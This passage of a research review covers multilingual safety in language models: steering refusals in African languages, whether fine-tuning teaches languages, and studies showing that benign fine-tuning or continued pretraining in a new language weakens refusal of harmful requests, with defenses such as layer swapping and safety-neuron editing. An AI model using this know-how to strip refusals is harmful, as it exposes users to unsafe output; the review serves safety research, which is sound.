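In Igala and Igbo, the model refused many more harmful prompts than harmless ones. In Hausa and Swahili, it refused both at nearly the same rate, so it was refusing prompts in general. The abstract's claim that fewer than 8% of harmless prompts were affected on Mistral and Qwen holds for Igala but not for Yoruba or Hausa.

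Faruna's starting rates are also doubtful. He reports that a Qwen model refused 11% of harmful prompts in Arabic and 1% in Yoruba, but Aziz and colleagues found rates of 82.5% and 43.5% for the same model. The prompts differed, but his measure probably missed many refusals. The same error could partly explain the apparent drop in Arabic, which he attributes to a geometric mismatch with English.

Faruna also read 128 of the flagged answers himself. In the smaller models, most of the "refusals" were statements of uncertainty about the language, with no sign that the model had recognised the request as harmful. This is the clearest support in any of these studies for the sceptical view, since pushing these models along the English refusal direction mostly produced confusion that looked like safety. He acknowledges that the gains for these models are upper bounds.

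Llama 3.1 70B did better, with refusal of harmful prompts rising by 96 to 100 points in all four main languages. In the audit, 92% of the flagged answers in Yoruba and 84% in Igala counted as genuine refusals. A larger model may understand enough Yoruba for the English mechanism to work once something activates it. But Faruna did not measure how often the 70B model refused harmless prompts, and without that measurement for Yoruba, even a perfect score on harmful prompts could come from a model that refuses everything. He infers from what he calls near-zero changes in the model's predictions that its abilities survived, although his published values for Yoruba and Igala exceed the limit he had set for acceptable change.

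## Whether fine-tuning teaches a language or draws out what pretraining supplied

A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it for the right reason, so its command of a language limits what safety training can achieve in that language. Fine-tuning on a few thousand instructions mostly helps a model use languages it learned in pretraining. Continued pretraining on ordinary text can teach it a good deal of a language it handled poorly, as experiments in Chichewa, Māori and Basque show, but this needs far more data.

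### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should turn a base model into an assistant. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 selected prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, and asked crowd workers to compare the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as many training examples.

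Those comparisons measured people's preferences, which depend partly on style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used standardised tests with objective answers. Scores kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples, and suitable training also made models better at taking in new knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

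Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity. The complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

where P is a program that can use the model and must itself contain any examples or weight changes it needs. If pretraining supplied the ability, a very short program should be enough to reach a high score. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

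For translation from English into French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That is about 500 bytes, far too little to hold a French vocabulary, so the model must have known French already, as the hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is a poor description of Llama 2 in Icelandic, where translations improved little without continued pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test a low-resource language, but their definition implies that the program would be long where pretraining supplied little of a language, because it would have to contain the missing words and grammar.

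In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of alignment that changing only the model's output layer can reproduce. That part was large, especially for safety, but it did not account for all of alignment.

### English instructions and a few others

Early multilingual evidence mostly favoured the hypothesis that fine-tuning draws out what pretraining supplied. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), Muennighoff, Sutawika and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM, a model pretrained on 46 languages, on a large collection of English tasks. Its score on a sentence-completion task in other languages rose by more than 50%. Because the fine-tuning data contained none of those languages, the gain must have come from better use of what BLOOM had learned in pretraining.

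With fine-tuning data in all 46 languages, the models also improved in languages that their developers had never meant to include. Muennighoff and colleagues found traces of these languages in BLOOM's pretraining data, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning can supply a missing language. Thai made up 0.006% of the data they examined, which would come to about 20 million tokens in the full corpus. The models were tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might beat chance on this task with little understanding of the language.

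Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, asked how few examples would do. They fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 instructions, using machine translation for the 11 languages other than English. For each language, a larger PaLM 2 compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model tuned on the full set in that language. The score is

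100 × (wins + ½ ties) / comparisons

so 50 means that the two models are equally good. Replacing 1% of the English examples with 40 examples spread over the 11 other languages markedly improved the answers in those languages. In a second experiment only six languages appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the six that did not appear improved too.

Fewer than four examples per language can't teach a model Finnish or Swahili, so fine-tuning must have drawn on what PaLM 2 had already learned in pretraining. However, all 12 languages were among the 50 best represented in its pretraining data. The scores are also relative, so a 50 in Swahili means parity with a model tuned entirely on Swahili instructions, which might itself write poor Swahili. Native speakers checked the quality of these comparison models only in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew.

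In April 2026, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues published *English is Not All You Need*, a much larger test with 220 fine-tuning experiments on base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to solve maths problems or to write calls to software tools, using the same examples translated into each language. The table gives the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding one language to English-only training.

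| Language of the test | Tool calls | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Other languages outside English | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| English | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Skills transfer between languages, but examples in the target language help around three to five times as much. This doesn't prove that the models learned more of the language in general, because ten thousand translated maths problems may only teach a model the words that maths problems use. The bilingual sets also had twice as many examples as the English-only ones, although the problems were the same. With more languages in the training mixture, transfer to languages outside it became strong, but it remained limited for low-resource languages unlike those in the training data.

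*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning on 1,000 maths problems. Training Qwen2.5 7B on the English problems and their translations raised its accuracy in low-resource languages from 29.5% to 36.3%. A set that small is unlikely to have taught the model much new language. Average accuracy across all the non-English languages still trailed English by 22.6 points, which suggests a limit to what this kind of training can draw out.

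### What ordinary text adds

Continued pretraining uses far more text than instruction tuning. The Chichewa experiment described below used 433 million tokens, nearly 600 times as many as LIMA. A few thousand translated instructions will leave out much of a language's vocabulary, while a corpus of that size repeats common words in many contexts and inflections. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which introduces a suite of models adapted to African languages, describes continued pretraining as a primary way to adapt models to languages under-represented in their original corpus. The main risk of continued pretraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it learns from new text. Developers reduce this risk by mixing in data like that used in the earlier training.

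Training on more text, including translated instructions, does not by itself change the tokeniser, the component that cuts words into pieces. Developers fix the tokeniser before pretraining, usually on a corpus with little low-resource text, so it may split a Wolof word into several fragments where an English word would be one token. Continued pretraining teaches the model what sequences of fragments mean, but Wolof text still takes more tokens and more time to process. To shorten the token sequences, a developer has to add new tokens to the vocabulary and train the model to use them, which takes a good deal of text. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with this, using its continued-pretraining data.

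Native text also contains local knowledge. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) compares models pretrained on native Indonesian with models pretrained on English text machine-translated into Indonesian. After fine-tuning on identical translated examples, the two performed similarly at judging sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models pretrained on native text still scored 3 to 11 points higher at detecting toxic language. Societies differ in what they consider insulting, and translated English text is a poor source for learning what Indonesians do.

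Translated text also has its own style, called translationese, which keeps traces of the source language even in professional translations. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) tested the effect by training small English models on English text translated from 24 languages. Models trained on translations had higher perplexity (a form of the per-token pretraining loss) on native English, meaning they predicted it less well, and were worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Because these were English models, the size of the effect in Hausa or Igbo is unknown, but machine translation into those languages is usually worse than into English.

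### Chichewa and Māori

The most complete recent attempt to add a language to a model is *BYOL* (Bring Your Own Language; Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), from a Microsoft research lab. It sorts languages by how many words they have in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text. Languages with 5 million to 2 billion words count as low-resource, and Zamir and colleagues recommend continued pretraining for them. They tried it on Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and on Māori.

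The researchers chose Gemma 3 as the base model because, of the candidates, it best preserved the meaning of English sentences translated into Chichewa and back. They built a corpus with equal parts of Chichewa web text, English educational text, and English educational text machine-translated into Chichewa. They used GPT-5 models to rewrite the text for clarity and remove harmful material. The Māori corpus, made in the same way, had 745 million tokens. The table shows scores before and after continued pretraining. The exam is a professionally translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the translation score measures how much the model's translations from English overlap with human translations.

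| Language and model size | Average of 12 benchmarks | Knowledge exam | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa, 4B | 40.0 → 51.8 | 50.8 → 55.3 | 23.2 → 48.7 |
| Chichewa, 12B | 50.7 → 57.3 | 60.8 → 64.5 | 41.1 → 49.5 |
| Māori, 4B | 36.1 → 47.7 | 39.0 → 45.5 | 21.1 → 49.6 |
| Māori, 12B | 44.9 → 51.8 | 45.0 → 49.0 | 36.1 → 49.7 |

The smaller model caught up with the larger one in translation but not on the exam. It seems the added text taught both models to write the language, while their general knowledge still depended mostly on size and original pretraining. The contrast was more extreme for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. Its score for translating into Chichewa rose from 12.9 to 40.5, but its exam score stayed around chance.

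Zamir and colleagues also built up the 4B model's Chichewa corpus in stages. Raw Chichewa text raised the average score from 40.0 to 48.8, about three quarters of the total gain. Rewriting the text and adding English raised it to 49.6, and adding translated text raised it to 51.8. The last gain may overstate the benefit of translated text, because that step also enlarged the corpus and nine of the twelve benchmarks were themselves machine-translated.

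The size of the weight changes mattered as well. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, brought the average to 43.6 in a small configuration and 49.6 in a much larger one, compared with 51.8 from training all the weights. LoRA therefore added less Chichewa than full training did, although supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis often point out that such small additions are enough to make a model follow instructions.

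After this the team fine-tuned the model on instructions in both languages. The resulting specialist was strong in Chichewa but had lost ability in many other languages, so they merged it with Google's own chat version of Gemma:

M = G_base + α (G_chat − G_base) + β (E − G_base)

Here G_base is Gemma after pretraining, G_chat is Google's chat version and E is the specialist. Each bracket contains the weight changes from one course of training. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.6, the 4B model recovered nearly all its other languages. It averaged 50.9 on the Chichewa tests for chat models, compared with 36.9 for Gemma's 4B chat version and 49.9 for the 27B one. It is unclear how much of that came from instruction tuning, because the main experiments don't include a version with instruction tuning but without continued pretraining.

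### Basque text and Basque instructions

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, did make that comparison in Basque. They started from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the base model after continued pretraining in Basque, and Meta's chat model. They combined these with ordinary Basque text, English instructions and machine-translated Basque instructions, giving 18 models. They ran benchmarks and had about 1,680 Basque speakers compare answers, producing 12,890 judgements.

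Ordinary Basque text helped most when a model had no other source of Basque, raising benchmark scores by up to 12 points. When that text was missing, translated instructions evidently made up for part of the loss. But the Llama model that translated them had already been trained on the Basque corpus, so the instructions reflected some of what it had learned from native text.

Starting from the English-centred chat model worked better than starting from a base model and teaching it to follow instructions. The speakers judged a 70-billion-parameter version, trained without any Basque instructions, to be close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results fit both sides of the argument, because the model needed Basque text to learn Basque but could carry over its ability to follow instructions from English. But Basque has a fairly large amount of text for a low-resource language. The corpus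 had about 3.5 billion tokens, some 24 times as many as the Chichewa web text in the BYOL mixture.

### Translated instructions and native ones

Few low-resource languages have many instructions originally written in them. Aya, a project led by Cohere's research lab, asked speakers of dozens of languages to write instructions and answers, and released these along with much more translated and template-based data. For Chichewa and Māori, Zamir and colleagues used native Aya examples where they existed and translated others from English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Italian. Developers now typically use such collections this way. Zamir and colleagues tested only one mixture of instructions, so their results do not show how much the translated examples contributed.

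Better evidence that translated instructions help comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who replaced English task instructions with machine-translated ones. On the sentence-inference test, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 4 points with human-written instructions in other languages and fell by about as much with English instructions. The machine translations were imperfect, but they still taught the model to respond to instructions written by people.

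Faults in training data can carry over into a model's output. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) traces language models' unnaturally literal translations to supervised training on data in the same style, though it mainly studies English–Chinese and German–English translation. Instructions can also be hard to translate. According to Sainz and colleagues, translation systems trained on single sentences struggle with longer material such as computer code, where only some words should be translated.

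Developers therefore tend to mix sources. For the Wolof models, they chose Google Translate after comparing several systems, and native speakers rated the translations for faithfulness and the quality of the Wolof. The developers treat translations as imperfect but usable, and add native and bilingual material to compensate. Mixing sources also works for larger bodies of text. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Tamil models that trained on translated text and then on 2.5 billion native tokens predicted native text better than models trained only on 5 billion native tokens.

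Another option is to leave the instruction in a major language. *LuxInstruct* (2025) pairs about 390,000 instructions in English, French or German with answers in Luxembourgish. Fine-tuning on these pairs brought the model's internal representations of Luxembourgish closer to those of the other three languages, at least as effectively as all-Luxembourgish examples did. German instructions often did worse than all-Luxembourgish ones, although German is the most closely related to Luxembourgish of the three. Closer representations may help skills transfer, but they don't guarantee good Luxembourgish.

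### The routes side by side

| Route | Data used in these studies | What the model gains | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only instruction tuning | 1,000 examples in LIMA | A format for answers, and skills it can use in languages it knows | Weak transfer to distant low-resource languages |
| A few examples in other languages | 40 among 4,640 | Better instruction-following in languages it knows | Adds almost no vocabulary or facts |
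| Translated instructions | About 3,000 to 10,000 per language for single tasks | Task skills and some vocabulary | Literal phrasing, damaged code, subjects chosen for English speakers |
| Continued pretraining | 433 million tokens for Chichewa, a third of it from Chichewa web text; 3.5 billion for Basque | Vocabulary, grammar, local usage | Forgetting of other languages, noisy web text, no training in how to answer |
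| Translation at the time of use | Paired sentences to train a separate translator | Nothing, because the model works in English | Errors in translation reach the model and the user |

Fine-tuning on translated instructions differs from continued pretraining partly in the amount of text. A million translated instructions contain a lot of running text, and a model can learn some of a language from them, but they lack what speakers write for one another about their own affairs. Either method can also change how a model refuses, even when the added data contain nothing about safety.

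### Languages almost absent from pretraining

Few experiments cover languages with fewer resources than Chichewa. Muennighoff and colleagues' supposedly unseen languages were present in small amounts in the pretraining data, and Shaham and colleagues worked with major languages in PaLM 2's corpus. Telugu, which Dhaliwal and colleagues excluded from fine-tuning, has tens of millions of speakers and a sizeable web presence, so it can't represent languages that barely appear in a model's pretraining data.

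For languages with fewer than 5 million words in FineWeb2, Zamir and colleagues advise against training the language model. They state that models trained on so little text produce unintelligible output, but their experiments in this group, on the Canadian language Inuktitut, tested only translation. They trained a translator partly on records of Nunavut's legislature and used it to turn exam questions into English. Compared with direct questions in Inuktitut, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6 points and GPT-5's by 11.5 without teaching either model any Inuktitut. The scores were still lower than those on the original English questions.

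Supplying word meanings in the prompt is another way round the shortage. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) tested DeepSeek on identifying the topic of a sentence. In N'Ko, a West African written standard with its own script, the model scored 0.45 with solved examples in the prompt and 0.68 with word translations instead. In Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, the scores were 0.23 and 0.68. Solved examples help a model little if it can't read the words. But in Kachin, spoken mainly in Myanmar, solved examples did better, scoring 0.45 against 0.26 for word translations. Topic classification is also an undemanding test, since a few recognisable nouns can be enough to identify the topic.

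## What happens to refusal when a language is added later

Developers who adapt a model to a new language often start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. In Basque, this produced better assistants than starting from a base model. But the added text seldom contains refusals, and training on it changes the weights that produce refusals. In experiments so far, models have often refused less in the added language, and sometimes in English too, while a few have refused more. The outcome depends on the model at least as much as on the language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite earlier evidence that teaching a safety-trained model a new language, including an invented one, can weaken its safety even when all the training data are harmless.

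### Harmless training data in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues ran the broadest test of this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary English instructions with answers, checked that none concerned safety, and used the same model to translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned copies of six small chat models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each copy on only one language and normally for a single pass through the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds. Because the content is the same in all nine languages, any difference between copies of the same model should come from the language or the quality of the translation.

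To measure refusal, they used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. They translated the requests with Google Translate, because language models often refused to translate them, and native speakers rewrote any whose meaning had changed. They gave each tuned model the requests in English and in its training language. NLLB then translated the answers into English for an automatic judge. In samples, these translations kept the meaning of at least 91% of the answers in most languages but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog.

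The largest relative change was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after one pass through the Portuguese data. Its compliance with harmful English requests barely changed after English training and generally fell after training in the other languages, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the adapted Gemma models had become safer. In Llama 3.2 3B, compliance with English requests rose after training in any of the nine languages, but compliance in the training language rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

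The table gives compliance rates before and after training for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | (same) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | (same) |
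| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | (same) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The English rows act as a control, since they show what fine-tuning does when it adds no other language. In Gemma 3 1B, most of the damage to English refusals occurs even in this control. English training raised compliance by 35 points, and Hindi training raised it by only 11 points more. The training language mattered much more in Llama 3.2 1B, where English training raised compliance by 4 points, Portuguese by 15 and Hindi by 16.

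Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages usually amplifies the effect of English training. In about two thirds of cases, compliance in the training language grew by a larger factor than English compliance did after English training. But the same rise in percentage points gives a larger factor when the starting rate is lower. Hindi training did more harm to Gemma 3 1B than English training by this measure, because compliance with Hindi requests grew 2.5-fold after Hindi training, while compliance with English requests grew 2.2-fold after English training. In percentage points, however, compliance rose less in Hindi (25 points) than in English (35 points).

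Part of the effect also comes from a strong training setting. Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA and scaled up its weight changes more than usual so that 1,000 examples would have a clear effect. When they cut the scaling to a quarter of that, Gemma 3 1B complied with 44.1% of English requests after English training, 44.8% after Hindi and 36.8% after Portuguese. At this setting, training on another language did not weaken English refusals noticeably more than training on English did. Compliance with Portuguese requests still more than doubled, to 42.5%.

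In the own-language tests of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, compliance grew by a larger factor in languages with more resources than in scarcer ones, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 between growth and resource class. The correlations for the other four models were weaker and could be due to chance. Irish, the only class 2 language in the study, was also the only one that did not sharply raise compliance in Gemma 3 1B. However, it had the worst training data. Native speakers found 17% of the sampled Irish translations inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. The models' developers list all nine languages as supported, so the study shows what happens when training strengthens a language. The results may differ for a language that a model barely knows.

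### Capability scores and broken models

Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between models' compliance and their scores on a short version of the MMLU exam. Scores should fall as compliance rises if fine-tuning has weakened refusals by damaging the model in general, and should rise if the model complies more because it has become more capable. In Gemma 3 1B, and more weakly in Llama 3.2 3B, higher scores went with more compliance. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In the other three models, compliance mostly fell while scores held steady or improved. A developer therefore can't use a stable exam score as evidence that refusals have survived.

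After the training, Gemma 3 1B answered far more harmful requests but about as many harmless ones as before, so the training had weakened refusal specifically. Qwen3 0.6B answered fewer requests of both kinds, so its drop to 4.8% compliance in Hindi probably reflects a failing model rather than stronger refusal. When the team increased the training to five passes, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero across the models, which they also attribute to collapse.

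A few runs on larger models suggest that the pattern extends beyond very small ones. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the English and Hindi data, using the gentler setting. Llama again became more compliant with English requests, and the increase was larger after English training than after Hindi training. The Qwen models became less compliant, by amounts that differed between the languages.

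### Drift towards refusing or complying

To look for a cause, Hawkins and colleagues examined the hidden states. For each model they computed a difference-in-means direction v from 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts, four fifths of the way through the layers. They then measured how far training had moved it:

Δv = v_tuned − v_original

To compare models, they reduced each Δv to two dimensions and used its length as the amount of drift.

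The relationship between drift and refusal differed by model. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, the copies that had drifted least refused English requests more than before, while those that had drifted furthest behaved much as they had originally. In the two Llama models, the copies that had drifted least showed the largest rises in compliance, and refusal returned with greater drift. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance leaves a model uncertain about harmful requests, and that each type of model then falls back on its own default, which would be to comply for Llama 3.2 and to refuse for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models.

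The evidence for this is thin. Each model contributes only nine points, one per training language. In five of the six models, the copy trained in English had moved furthest, and its compliance rate often stayed among the closest to the original. A single point with large drift and little change in behaviour could produce much of the trend in either direction. The distance also doesn't show which way the hidden states moved. In the two-dimensional plots, the English copies lie apart from the rest and the Irish ones follow separate paths. The differences in outcome across models are well established, but the explanation based on default behaviour is still a hypothesis.

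### Continued pretraining without instructions

Hawkins and colleagues used only instruction data. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, instead continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7b-chat on 1 billion tokens of ordinary Traditional Chinese text, with no instruction or safety data. They measured toxicity rather than refusal, using prompts about minority groups that tend to provoke hateful text. The share of toxic output rose from 0.22% to 5.74% in Chinese and from 0.03% to 0.05% in English. The model without chat training scored 24.80% in Chinese, so most of the reduction from chat training remained.

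Toxicity in Chinese may have risen because Llama-2-7b-chat mostly stopped answering in English, the language of most of its safety training. Before the extra training, it answered Chinese prompts in English 99% of the time, and afterwards it answered mostly in Chinese. Li and Lee tried several ways of limiting the training, such as freezing some of the weights, and the versions that wrote more Chinese were generally also more toxic.

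| Version of Llama-2-7b-chat | Output in Chinese, given Chinese prompts | Toxic output in Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0.22% |
| LoRA, low learning rate | 29% | 0.79% |
| Attention weights frozen | 59% | 3.15% |
| All weights trained | 84% | 5.74% |
| LoRA, high learning rate | 91% | 7.97% |

The two columns come from different sets of prompts, so the table can't show whether the toxic answers were in Chinese. But the pattern suggests that the model had never learned to write safely in Chinese, and that training on the extra text exposed this weakness more than it erased safe behavior the model had already learned. The training also made the output more repetitive, raising the share of repeated four-token sequences on Chinese prompts from 10% to 55%.

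No study seems to have taken one safety-trained model, applied continued pretraining and instruction tuning separately in the same language, and compared refusals afterwards. The experiments by Li and Lee and by Hawkins and colleagues differ in model, language, amount of data and measure of harm. They show that either kind of training can do damage on its own, but not which does more per token or whether the damage adds up when a developer uses both.

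Testing finished regional models can't settle the question, because most have been through both stages. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models that companies and institutes had built for their own countries, including Thai and Nordic versions of Llama 3. It concluded that the developers had often neglected even basic safety standards, and it found no documented safety measures for the Thai and Nordic models. Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asia, gave the most unsafe answers of the models tested in *IndoSafety* (2025). Poor safety in such a model may mean that adaptation removed its refusals or that, like AfriqueQwen-8B, it never had any safety training.

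### Adding the chat weights back

Some developers avoid the problem by adapting the base model and adding the chat behaviour afterwards. *Chat Vector* (2023) took the difference between the weights of Llama 2's chat and base versions and added it to a base model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning for a new language. This preserved chat ability better than putting the chat model through the same adaptation. Some versions skipped fine-tuning, but they also had the difference added at the end, so the experiments don't isolate what each stage does to existing refusals. Zamir and colleagues, who merged their Chichewa and Māori models in a similar way, expect merging to preserve English-aligned behaviour but not to guarantee safety in other languages.

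### Layers from an English safety model

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, used the same idea to move safety training from one model to another. They made two kinds of expert from each of two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Language experts were trained on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and safety experts were trained only on 2,000 English safety examples. They then combined some layers from each kind of expert into a single model, with no further training.

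To choose the layers, they measured how much each specialist had changed. For layer l, the relative change is

n_l = ‖θ_l(expert) − θ_l(chat)‖ / ‖θ_l(chat)‖

where θ_l stands for the weights of the layer and the bars for their overall size. Dividing n_l by its sum over all layers gives p_l, the layer's share of that expert's total change. The choice depends on the difference

d_l = p_l(safety) − p_l(language)

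The hybrid takes a layer from the safety expert if d_l is above 0.001 and from the language expert if it is below −0.001. Otherwise, it averages the two experts' layers. For example, if a layer accounts for 4.0% of the safety expert's change and 3.0% of the language expert's, d_l is 0.01 and the layer comes from the safety expert. A finer version applies the rule separately to the two main parts of each layer, the attention block, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, and the MLP.

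In Llama, the safety expert had changed most in the middle layers and the language experts in the early and late ones. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that meaning is most similar across languages in the middle of a model. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili. The rule is also based only on the size of a change, so it can't show whether a layer that changed a lot has anything to do with refusal.

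Shin and Hwang tested the models on MultiJail with two automatic judges. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers according to Qwen3Guard, the judge that agreed more often with human annotators.

| Model and language | Original chat model | Language expert | English safety expert | Layer-wise hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 16.6 | 24.8 |
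| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 11.0 | 40.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 17.0 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 27.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, Telugu | 33.5 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 33.7 |

On average, language training raised the rate of unsafe answers from 32.6% to 37.8% in Llama and from 22.2% to 32.3% in Qwen. The hybrids lowered it to 18.7% in Llama and 21.5% in Qwen. A wide gap between languages remained, since the safety experts gave unsafe answers in English only 0.6% and 1.9% of the time.

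Most of the rise comes from Korean, a better-resourced language (class 4 in the system by Joshi and colleagues), although Shin and Hwang present it as a danger of adapting models to low-resource languages. Korean accounts for about nine tenths of the average increase in Llama and seven tenths in Qwen. They trained Llama's Korean expert with a learning rate at least six times as high as the others, which may explain much of its loss of refusals. The learning rate can't explain the difference in Qwen, where it was the same for the Korean, Bengali and Telugu experts. One possible reason is that the original Qwen was safest in Korean, so it had more refusals to lose there. This fits the correlations in the two small models that Hawkins and colleagues tested, where better-resourced languages were affected more.

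Although it had no training in the four languages, the English safety expert was safer on average than the hybrid in Llama, at 16.0%, and equally safe in Qwen. The language experts gained little on the tests used, which weakens the argument for swapping on the grounds that the hybrid also keeps what the language expert learned. In Llama, their average score fell from 37.3 to 35.3 on a multilingual version of MMLU and from 51.5 to 48.8 in maths, and rose by about a point in reading comprehension. Those tests may miss improvements in how well a model writes Bengali or Telugu. A stronger trial of the method would use a model whose adaptation had clearly added ability, such as the Chichewa one.

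The Swahili figures are the least reliable. The other judge, Gemma 3 27B, rated 72.9% of the original Qwen model's answers to Swahili prompts unsafe, while Qwen3Guard rated 27.2% unsafe. In a check of 50 prompts, the two judges agreed with human annotators 64% and 70% of the time. Swapping layers did not improve Qwen's Swahili answers by either judge's ratings. Shin and Hwang report no test of over-refusal, so some of the gains in other languages could come from the models refusing more often in general.

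### Editing the safety neurons

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, changed a much smaller part of the model. They looked for "safety neurons", MLP neurons whose activity differs strongly and consistently between harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several other languages, but by very different amounts. To see why, they measured the overlap between two languages' safety neurons by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. Overlap was high among high-resource languages, but lower among low-resource languages and between the two groups.

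Amplifying English neurons does little for a language that relies on other neurons, so Liang and colleagues instead altered the weights that feed the safety neurons. They wanted a harmful prompt in Bengali to activate these neurons as its English version does. If Δ is the change to the weights, they minimise

‖X_h Δ − D‖² + γ ‖X_s Δ‖² + λ ‖Δ‖²

Each row of X_h describes the input to the layer for a harmful prompt in the weaker language, and D is the gap between the neurons' present response and the English target. The first term is small when the edit closes that gap. X_s describes the input for harmless prompts, so the γ term penalises any effect on them, and the λ term keeps the edit small. The method also restricts Δ to a few independent directions so it can't fit the noise in a small sample. The problem has an exact solution that can be computed in one step, without training. The method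 needs translated prompts, but no refusals written in the weaker language.

The edit was tested on 313 harmful requests per language, machine-translated from English. The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after the edit. For Qwen2.5 7B, it also gives the number after MPO, a training method for multilingual safety.

| Language | Llama 3.2 3B, edit | Qwen2.5 7B, edit | Qwen2.5 7B, MPO | Qwen2.5 7B, MPO and edit |
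|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Chinese | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 10 → 2 | 21 → 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Japanese | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Bengali | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Hebrew | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 | 17 | 11 |

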